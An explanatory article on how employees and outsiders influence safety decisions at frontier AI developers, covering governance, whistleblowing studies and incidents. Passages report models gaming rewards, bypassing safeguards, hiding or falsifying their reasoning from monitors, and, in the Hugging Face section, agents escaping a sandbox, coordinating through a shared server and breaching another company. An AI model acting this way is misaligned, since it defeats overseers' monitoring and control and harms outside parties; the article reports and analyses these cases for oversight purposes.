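# Insider and outsider influence on safety in AI development

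## Who are the insiders and outsiders, and what counts as influence?

Insider and outsider influence on AI safety is the power that people inside and outside an AI company have over how safely it builds its systems. The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider is an employee, manager, director or contractor whose role in one of these companies gives them access to its non-public information. Everyone else is an outsider, including regulators, legislators, courts, journalists, independent evaluators, investors, campaigners and the public.

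An insider, such as an engineer, may know that a model failed a test but have no say over its launch, while an outsider, such as a legislature, can forbid the launch but may never hear of the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It proposed to reduce this opacity through legal protection for insiders who report problems, outside testing of models, and public disclosure by the companies. How much each of these measures achieves depends on who can change what a company does. Governments need to know this, and so do researchers who worry about advanced AI and have to decide whether to take a job at a frontier developer or work on the problem from outside.

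### How a frontier developer makes safety decisions

Research teams design and train the models, and product teams turn them into paid services. A safety team tests the models for dangerous abilities and builds safeguards. Executives settle disagreements between these teams, a board of directors oversees the executives, and investors supply much of the money. The details differ between companies. Google DeepMind is part of a listed company, Alphabet, while a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. OpenAI's arrangement is worth examining more closely because the company has published much of it and critics have studied it in detail.

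A company's model passes through three stages, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company first develops the model in a closed environment, then lets its own staff use it, and then offers it to customers. Most outsiders encounter a model only at the last stage.

Internal review is a company's own procedure for checking a model's risks before it trains the model further, gives it to staff or releases it. OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

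In September 2026 OpenAI moved towards giving safety staff more influence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally each document would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for a Chinese financial news site, that a colleague must then write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument. The reviewers include the research head or a vice-president, the safety lead and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

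Ordinary staff have a smaller formal role. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, only the Safety Advisory Group, the executives and a handful of senior safety, security, compliance and legal officers may propose changes to the rules. Engineers are not on that list, but the framework includes "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of an incident, along with automated monitoring, user complaints and notices from regulators or the press.

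Two boards oversee OpenAI's executives. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) that builds and sells the models. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Accounts of the committee's power differ. OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, had the authority to delay a release. In an interview that Fortune (2025) carried, Kolter more modestly said it could "request delays". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a PBC, describes what is supposed to be an effective right of approval, but says OpenAI has not published the contract language that would settle the point. The committee's members are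 also part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them watch the company.

Investors also exert indirect pressure, because a frontier developer needs their money for its next model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's conversion on terms that require its directors to leave stockholders' financial interests out of safety and security decisions. However, the Foundation, which oversees safety, holds a stake that Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion, so it gains financially when the company does.

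### What outsiders can do

Governments can compel companies to act, sometimes by withholding permission and more often by legislating. OpenAI could not restructure over the objections of the two attorneys general, who secured 20 concessions in return for not objecting. Laws differ from standards, which are agreed written specifications of good practice and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. OpenAI says its approach draws on several standards, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Neither is binding on its own, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act exposes OpenAI to penalties if the company breaks the framework it published to comply with the Act.

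Courts can make people answer questions they have declined to answer elsewhere. In the 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the safety committee had ever held up a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Not For Private Gain reports that he later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leadership, that the committee had formally requested delays twice. The lawsuit was not about those delays, but it brought out a fact about internal review that the public had no other way to learn.

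Journalists and campaigners cannot order a company to do anything, but they can expose its conduct, and the embarrassment sometimes has an effect. In October 2024, after a damaging public row over its non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI published its policy for staff who report problems, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The timing suggests that the row prompted the publication, but does not prove it.

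Independent evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices, can produce evidence that does not rely on the company's word, but they need access to do so. Under OpenAI's legal framework, the company "may" seek input from outside experts but does not have to. Investors and large customers can withhold money without needing a statute, but the threat is effective only if enough of them know and care about the same danger. The wider public acts mostly through the other groups listed, by voting, protesting or cancelling subscriptions.

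### A blurred boundary

Some people don't fit neatly into either group. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a director of its Foundation and a member of the safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. It also states that in his government post he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

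Such a career can be read in two ways, both of which could be true of the same hire. The Foundation presents Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and his experience of government testing as a strength. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) places the appointment among a series of similar hires that critics say AI companies make to influence regulation.

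Directors raise a milder form of the problem. Kolter's main job is at a university, but he is an insider because he sees confidential safety assessments as a director. Whether he is independent is a separate question. Until Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain points out that two other recent directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

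An evaluator under contract can see an unreleased model as an insider would, but works for an outside organization. One embedded in the company for weeks is even closer to being an insider. If the developer also pays for the evaluation or can refuse the next contract, the evaluator has a reason to soften criticism. Former employees, by contrast, lose their access when they leave, so their information is good at first but becomes outdated. It makes sense to classify all of these people by the role they hold when a decision is made, and to consider separately who pays them.

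### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for what unhappy insiders do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. They can exit, as customers do when they change brands and employees do when they resign. Or they can use voice, which means complaining, arguing or organising to improve the place while they stay. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives them time to try voice.

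For a customer, exit is usually easy, while voice takes effort and may achieve nothing. Hirschman argued that where exit is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones who would have complained the loudest. His example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The most demanding shippers had already moved to the roads, and public money covered the railway's losses, so neither the lost business nor the complaints forced a change. The possibility of exit can also help voice, because managers listen harder to someone who might really leave, but leaving too early weakens voice. Scholars who reviewed three decades of work on these ideas were disappointed by the evidence for them, and the scheme is probably better for sorting cases than for predicting them.

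The distinction between exit and voice sorts the AI cases well enough. A safety researcher who resigns quietly to join a competitor has chosen exit, leaving one fewer critic at the company's launch meetings. Public resignation, in which someone leaves and openly states their safety objections, combines exit with voice, but the person now speaks from outside. Christiano's return shows that exit need not be final.

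Whistleblowing is a form of voice in which an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who may be able to act on it. Transformer reports, based on a journalist's long experience with such sources, that whistleblowers usually raise the matter informally first, often more than once. Almost all then try an official channel, and they approach the media or legislators only when that fails. Companies sometimes call a whistleblower a disgruntled employee instead. Executives also fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

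### The five steps of leverage

Resigning, complaining or suing counts as influence only if it changes a decision. From here on, "leverage" means the ability to change a safety decision from what it would otherwise have been, in a way that lasts. A warning that executives ignore has no leverage, and neither does a warning about a launch they were already going to postpone.

To have leverage, a person has to notice a danger, judge it correctly, speak up, reach someone with the power to act, and see the action last. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given success at the steps before it, all five succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A single weak step can lower the overall chance sharply. If the chance is 90 per cent at four steps but only 10 per cent at reaching someone with power, the overall chance is under 7 per cent. Making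 the four strong steps certain raises it only to 10 per cent, while doubling the chance at the weak step raises it to 13. These figures are made up, but the arithmetic shows why observant, well-meaning people throughout a company may still change nothing.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier developer reviews safety test results a week before a launch. The log shows that the new model complied with 31 of 400 dangerous requests. Company rules allow at most four.

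She could easily have missed it. Her managers read a summary page that averages sixty tests, and the average looks fine.

After noticing the number, she has to decide what it means. The model may be unsafe, or the grading script may be counting refusals as answers. A false alarm would delay the launch unnecessarily and make colleagues trust her less next time, but if she wrongly blames the script, an unsafe model will be released. Real teams also misjudge warning signs. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed AI agents in separate test environments exchanging messages but did not grasp the significance. Weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

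The engineer reads all 31 answers and confirms that the model complied. She now has to speak up, but the product team has announced a launch date, and much of her pay is in company shares whose value may depend on the launch. Nobody would blame her for staying quiet, because nobody else has opened the log.

Suppose an employee warns her manager about a model's safety. The manager agrees but has no power to stop a launch, so the warning has to reach the group that reviews the model or an executive who can order a delay. If they dismiss it, she might write to the board's safety committee or to a regulator. An outsider would then have the power to act but would rely on her for the facts.

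Suppose the head of safety does postpone the launch, and engineers repair the safeguard in ten days. Two months later the next model fails the same test, but the company is again in a hurry and an executive approves the release. The warning made one release safer but didn't change how the company makes these decisions. Its effect would have lasted if the company had adopted a rule against releasing any model that fails the test, and had let someone outside the company check compliance. A regulator could impose such a rule on every developer at once, but would first have to find out that models are failing tests like this one.

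## Do employees see dangers that outsiders miss?

A regulator, journalist or investor usually learns of a failed safety test only if someone at the company mentions it. This is the main reason to think employees notice dangers first. The evidence only partly supports that idea. Employees see far more than outsiders, but they sometimes misread what they see or keep quiet about it, and people with no access to the company have also found serious problems.

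### What only insiders can see

Outsiders may glimpse what an unreleased model can do without being able to examine it. In November 2026, for example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased version of the company's model Claude had helped to produce the proof. The public could see from the proof how capable the model was, but not whether it followed instructions or tried to get around its safeguards.

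A model can also misbehave during training, long before anyone decides whether to release it. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breaks a rule and an engineer fixes the fault the next day, the only record may be a few lines in the company's logs.

Skipped tests are even harder to spot from outside. A published safety report lists the tests that staff ran, but readers can't tell whether staff dropped another test or cut it short. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, helped draft its risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, so he could compare one launch with the next. After resigning, he wrote that the company hurried from launch to launch without the careful controls he thought it needed, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report.

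Companies also rarely publish their internal disagreements. When a developer announces a new model, outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff supported the launch or opposed it.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

One such disagreement became public on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

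The sources described two technical problems, one with reinforcement learning and one with monitoring. In reinforcement learning, more capable models are better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards, and they may bypass a safeguard if that raises their score. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

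The insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and never release them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

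OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a recent model in order to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the strongest models were hard to control.

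Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they were anonymous and some worked outside the two companies. People who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than colleagues who don't, so readers cannot tell from the article how common these fears are. The general warning was not new either. In September Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills added detail about how the models behaved in tests, and reported that many of the staff who knew the models doubted they should be released.

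Keeping the strongest models in-house would widen the information gap. Customers could still buy products built with such a model, but independent evaluators could not test the model itself unless the company gave them access.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

AI incidents are too recent and too few to give reliable figures on who notices trouble first, but corporate fraud has a longer record. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders brought against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

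In 152 of the cases, that was someone other than the company's own management or board. The main groups were:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator | 7% |
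| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Financial analysts accounted for most of the rest. Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. Dyck and colleagues thought that few frauds, if any, could happen without several employees knowing. So in most of the 152 cases, some insiders probably knew about the fraud, but an outsider made it public.

Employees' true share may be higher, because a journalist or short seller could have had a secret tip from one of them. The study also credits whoever started a scandal, even if someone else supplied better evidence later. For Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower.

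People and organisations with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than those relying on public information. But when the researchers gave more weight to the frauds with the largest fines and settlements, this advantage disappeared and the journalists' share rose to about a quarter. Their explanation was that the effort of digging for information matters less when the stakes are high. A reporter may spend months on a scandal at a famous company, but is unlikely to do so for a minor irregularity at an obscure one.

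Of the employees who gave their names when they spoke up, 82 per cent alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly as a result. Many others stayed anonymous, although the manuscript gives their share as 45 per cent in one place and 37 per cent in another.

Money also affected who came forward. American law lets a person who reports fraud against the government collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for the possibility that health care companies had flatter hierarchies, which would let more staff see what executives were doing. Employees in other industries probably also saw frauds but had less reason to report them.

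Newer figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members submit cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered nearly a quarter of all cases. Internal audits found another 15 per cent and reviews by managers 13 per cent, while external audits found 3 per cent at most. Customers and suppliers gave about a third of the tips, so outsiders who deal with a company regularly can notice a good deal too.

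The ACFE also asked whom whistleblowers told when they went to a person instead of using a hotline or other formal channel. The most common choice was their direct supervisor, at 32 per cent. Frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with seven months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring.

Fraud is an imperfect guide to AI safety. The ACFE's cases are thefts and other abuses that harm the employer, so a manager has good reason to welcome a report. An AI engineer who warns about a model may be asking the employer to give up a profitable launch, which puts the engineer in a position closer to that of the employees Dyck and colleagues studied.

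Investigators can settle most questions about fraud by checking the accounts, because the money has already gone missing. A warning about an AI model is often a forecast, and two honest engineers may read the same test results differently. It's also possible that nobody at the company knows when a model is hiding its reasoning, whereas in a fraud at least the fraudster knows what is happening.

Both sets of figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered, and the shareholder lawsuits also leave out frauds that companies stopped early. Similarly, public AI cases probably understate how much insiders catch, because outsiders never hear about the faults that engineers notice and fix before release.

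### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack at the time. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet connection. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

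Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response (Business Standard's version of the article, 2026).

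OpenAI later described the weeks before the breach in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts that account in chronological order. Much of it concerns Artifactory, a software package server that the agents could reach from their sandbox.

- 7 and 8 May: OpenAI starts training an experimental model. One agent has an impossible task, because it needs a file from Google Drive and has no internet access. It attacks Artifactory without success, but discovers that it can save files there.
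- Mid-May: A second agent is missing a file that someone left out by accident. It saves a note on Artifactory asking whether other agents have the file. More agents find the note, and the server becomes a message board.
- 26 May: Agents trick Artifactory into fetching material from the internet for them.
- 11 June: OpenAI starts training another experimental model, which it calls "highly persistent". This model can read the messages that earlier ones left.
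- 26 June: Agents find a flaw in Artifactory that nobody had known about and use it to run their own commands on the server.
- 4 July: The agents overload Artifactory and it stops working. OpenAI deletes the messages, cancels the stolen credentials and repairs the flaw.
- Later in July: Agents find another unknown flaw in Artifactory, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff saw some of this as it happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company noticed in late May that models were escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation run. Sabin (2026) found in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Outsiders had no access to the sandbox or its logs, so only insiders could have stopped the agents at this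 stage, and they misjudged what they saw.

Each company then detected a different part of the breach. Hugging Face discovered that an attacker was using certain credentials and revoked them. OpenAI noticed that its models were behaving unexpectedly, investigated, and asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that the agents had obtained. OpenAI learned that its own models were the attackers only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked those credentials because of an attack. Hugging Face, an outsider, had found the break-in without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI had the records needed to explain it.

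OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). The company published its technical report on 26 August, and METR, an independent evaluator, released the results of its own inquiry the same day.

### What staff foresaw and what outsiders revealed

The two employees who wrote to the executives had found a real weakness. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. In October it added that when engineers replayed the incident, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because the engineers know that an attack is coming and roughly what it looks like. Even so, the result suggests that the kind of monitoring the employees wanted could have given OpenAI time to step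 in.

However, the employees foresaw the danger only in fairly general terms. They warned that monitoring was too weak, and nothing in the reports suggests that they expected agents to build a message board or attack another company. It's also unclear how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received. If staff had sent fifty similar emails that year and only two had come before a serious incident, the executives would have struggled to pick out those two in advance. But the executives' reported reply was about the release schedule, and gave no sign that they had looked into the danger and found it small.

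The public learned about the emails from journalists, and the staff warnings came out only because employees were willing to talk and a newspaper was willing to publish. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had already complained that the technical report contained essentially nothing about what employees were thinking. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later wrote to OpenAI about its dismissal of three safety researchers. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they pointed out that the company's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the warnings.

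Outsiders also discovered some of the agents' activity themselves. Three weeks after OpenAI published its report, researchers who had reviewed the activity said that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) dated this to nearly two months before the breach that drew the world's attention. The agents had left traces on Hugging Face's systems as well as OpenAI's, so investigators did not have to rely on OpenAI alone.

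Independent security researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and further flaws that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. OpenAI's own staff had either missed these flaws or left them in place. The researchers said that OpenAI disregarded their reports at first. OpenAI disputes this, and its spokesperson said that the company acts on such reports at once and takes staff concerns seriously, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation.

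The same summary reports more than a dozen incidents involving OpenAI's systems. The systems tried to break into organisations and US government websites without being instructed to. They also hid their mistakes, made up data and uploaded files to the public internet without permission. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped from tests and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge.

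Outsiders can discover an AI incident more easily when it leaves evidence outside the company. An attack on a government website leaves traces on the government's servers, which officials may find even if the developer reports nothing. When a model invents data in an internal experiment, it harms no one outside the company, and the engineer running the experiment may be the only person able to notice. The public will learn of it only if the company or an employee discloses it.

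## How does whistleblowing work, and does it change what companies do?

The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring started by raising the problem inside the company, as many whistleblowers do. Typically someone notices a problem, gathers evidence, perhaps gets advice, and tells the employer. If nothing happens, they may go to a regulator or a journalist, and the company then has to decide how to respond. A report can fail at any of these steps.

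### Where reports fail

A potential whistleblower needs to know enough to recognise the problem. Beri and Baker (2026) examined well-known cases from 15 industries in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. In at least 90 per cent of them, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. At a frontier developer, different teams may each hold part of that knowledge. One engineer might know that colleagues cut a test short and another might see the model behave oddly, without either learning what the other knows. The danger may also involve no breach of law or company rules, which makes it harder to tell whether there is anything to report.

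The employee then needs evidence that a stranger could check, such as a dated test log or an email. Without it, a manager can reasonably treat the warning as one person's opinion. At least 77 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported while they still had their jobs, when they could probably still see the records. But collecting documents is risky, because the company may trace who opened them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports insiders who want to raise concerns. It lists an anonymous report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who could have leaked information to the press.

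AIWI recommends talking to a lawyer before raising a concern, even inside the company, because an employee's protection depends on what they have signed and whom they have already told. Many people probably skip this step. Beri and Baker had the impression that whistleblowers were often too distressed to make good decisions, and they cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. An employment lawyer may also be unable to judge whether a model's test result is alarming.

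Many employees first tell their supervisor, who may be responsible for the launch that the report would delay. A formal hotline bypasses the supervisor, but its staff may know how to investigate harassment or false expenses and not how to read a safety evaluation. Employees also stay quiet when they expect nothing to happen. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and that sample leaves out employees who stayed quiet.

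A regulator can help only if it has authority over the problem and enough staff to find the serious reports among the others. In its 2024 fiscal year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips and paid rewards to 47 whistleblowers. These figures don't give a success rate, because most tips are unhelpful and rewards can come years after the tip. But they suggest that a good tip could easily get stuck in a queue, especially since critics say only 30 to 50 people sort them. Journalists can act faster, but they have to verify the story and interest readers in it, which is difficult when the fault is technical and hasn't hurt anyone yet.

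Even a company that responds may fix one problem and otherwise carry on as before. At least two-thirds of the cases that Beri and Baker studied involved an organisation that had already had a whistleblower, and at least 53 per cent involved one that later had another. The typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees, so repeated scandals are not surprising, but exposure did not end misconduct in most cases.

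### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri, of the University of Oxford, and Baker, of the research institute RAND, wanted to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened. They marked a question as unclear when the sources did not settle it, so many of their results are ranges. The lower figure counts only the confirmed cases, and the higher one adds the unclear ones.

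At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third also held a grudge. Money motivated 27 per cent. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, may have been motivated by money alone. These figures provide little evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Whistleblowers also have reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case, but could not remove the problem entirely.

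Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside it. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. This only partly fits the usual account, which Transformer also gave, that nearly all whistleblowers try an official channel at work before they go to the press. The trend towards outsiders matches earlier research and suggests that internal reports often failed to satisfy the whistleblowers.

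Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

Beri and Baker made ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. The office should pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the SEC does with 10 to 30 per cent. The share should perhaps be larger for AI, because people at leading AI companies may be giving up very high pay. Fines should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The law should forbid retaliation, and the government should offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence, as at least four in the sample did. The office should accept anonymous tips, secure its computers well enough to keep names secret, and employ enough staff to read the tips it receives. It should also advertise through press releases and compulsory training, win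 public endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

One objection to rewards is that they attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage as long as the office rarely acts on them. Another objection is that payment might weaken people's moral reasons for speaking up, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that experiments on this have conflicting results. They also warn that a very generous scheme could give companies an excuse to resist safety audits, and suggest that introducing one gradually may work better. A more basic difficulty for AI is that the reward is a share of a fine, so an engineer who reports a dangerous but legal training run would earn nothing.

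The sample cannot show how often whistleblowing works, because Beri and Baker included only people whose reports succeeded. If 1,000 employees reported serious problems and 30 of them succeeded and became famous, a study of those 30 would look the same as if only 40 people had reported. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording whistleblowers' earlier failed attempts and looking at colleagues who had kept quiet, but most failures leave no public record.

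A sample of famous cases also underrepresents anonymous whistleblowers, because people whose names never came out are unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Only 13 per cent of the sample sought anonymity, whereas 16 of the 22 AI and technology cases that AIWI published were anonymous. The sample has only 30 cases, so one person shifts each percentage by more than three points.

### Ordinary reports inside companies

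Most internal reports never become news, so studying them requires companies' own records. For their 2020 study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records on many American public companies from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other businesses. Companies whose employees made more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines afterwards, and to pay smaller amounts.

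One explanation for the better record of companies with more internal reports is that reports let managers fix problems before a court or regulator gets involved. But a company whose managers listen to staff may both receive more reports and break fewer rules, so the reports could be a sign of good management and not the cause of the better record. Companies that promote a hotline may also spend more on lawyers and compliance staff. Researchers can adjust for a company's size or industry, but employees' trust in their managers is much harder to measure. To establish cause, researchers would need something that made employees report more without changing how well the company was run.

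The result also provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. Lawsuits and fines measure harm that the law already recognises, and a frontier developer could avoid both while training a model that nobody can control. The study does give a reason to worry about a developer whose safety hotline never receives a report, since employees may not trust the hotline.

### Facebook, Google and Microsoft

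In 2021, Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and US authorities thousands of pages of internal documents she had copied, which indicated that the company knew its products harmed some users. AIWI states that her testimony directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. She may have strengthened both laws or helped them pass, but she did not start either, because the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft in May 2021, months before she went public. Legislators could read Facebook's own research instead of relying on her word, an advantage most whistleblowers lack.

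Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google said the paper fell short of its standards and that it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. About 7,000 people signed an open letter in protest, members of Congress made inquiries, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics. AIWI partly credits her case for Google's responsible AI unit. The unit is a lasting change, but it doesn't show that Google handled any later model more cautiously.

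Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, would produce violent and sexualised pictures. He wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and to members of the Senate. Microsoft kept the product on sale but updated some of its safety features, and OpenAI, whose image model the product used, publicly acknowledged the problem. Of the three complaints, Jones's was the narrowest and led to the most direct fix. Anyone with an account could check his claim by typing in a prompt, and Microsoft could block prompts without withdrawing the product.

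AIWI reports that the company changed something in all six cases it names. The others include Jack Poulson, who spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China and then resigned. His campaigning contributed to the project's cancellation, a bigger concession than a repaired filter. But AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 and did not ask the companies for their side. It also had reason to favour successes, because it exists to encourage people to speak up. Its claims about causes are inconsistent too. It credits Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, with influencing California's frontier AI law, but says elsewhere in the same article that the direct link is unknown.

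Leaked documents can prompt government action without a named whistleblower. In August 2025, journalists published internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

### Resigning in public

People who resign publicly can skip most of the whistleblowing process, because they need no documents or regulator and their employer can no longer fire them. However, they often give the public a general judgement about the company instead of a specific fact that somebody could investigate.

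Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests that the post may have influenced the board, but the company was also starting to train a new frontier model, and no public evidence shows that the post was the reason.

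In February 2026, safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team, warned in a post that "the world is in peril". At most about a million people saw the post in its first two days, and politicians reacted far less than they would in the autumn.

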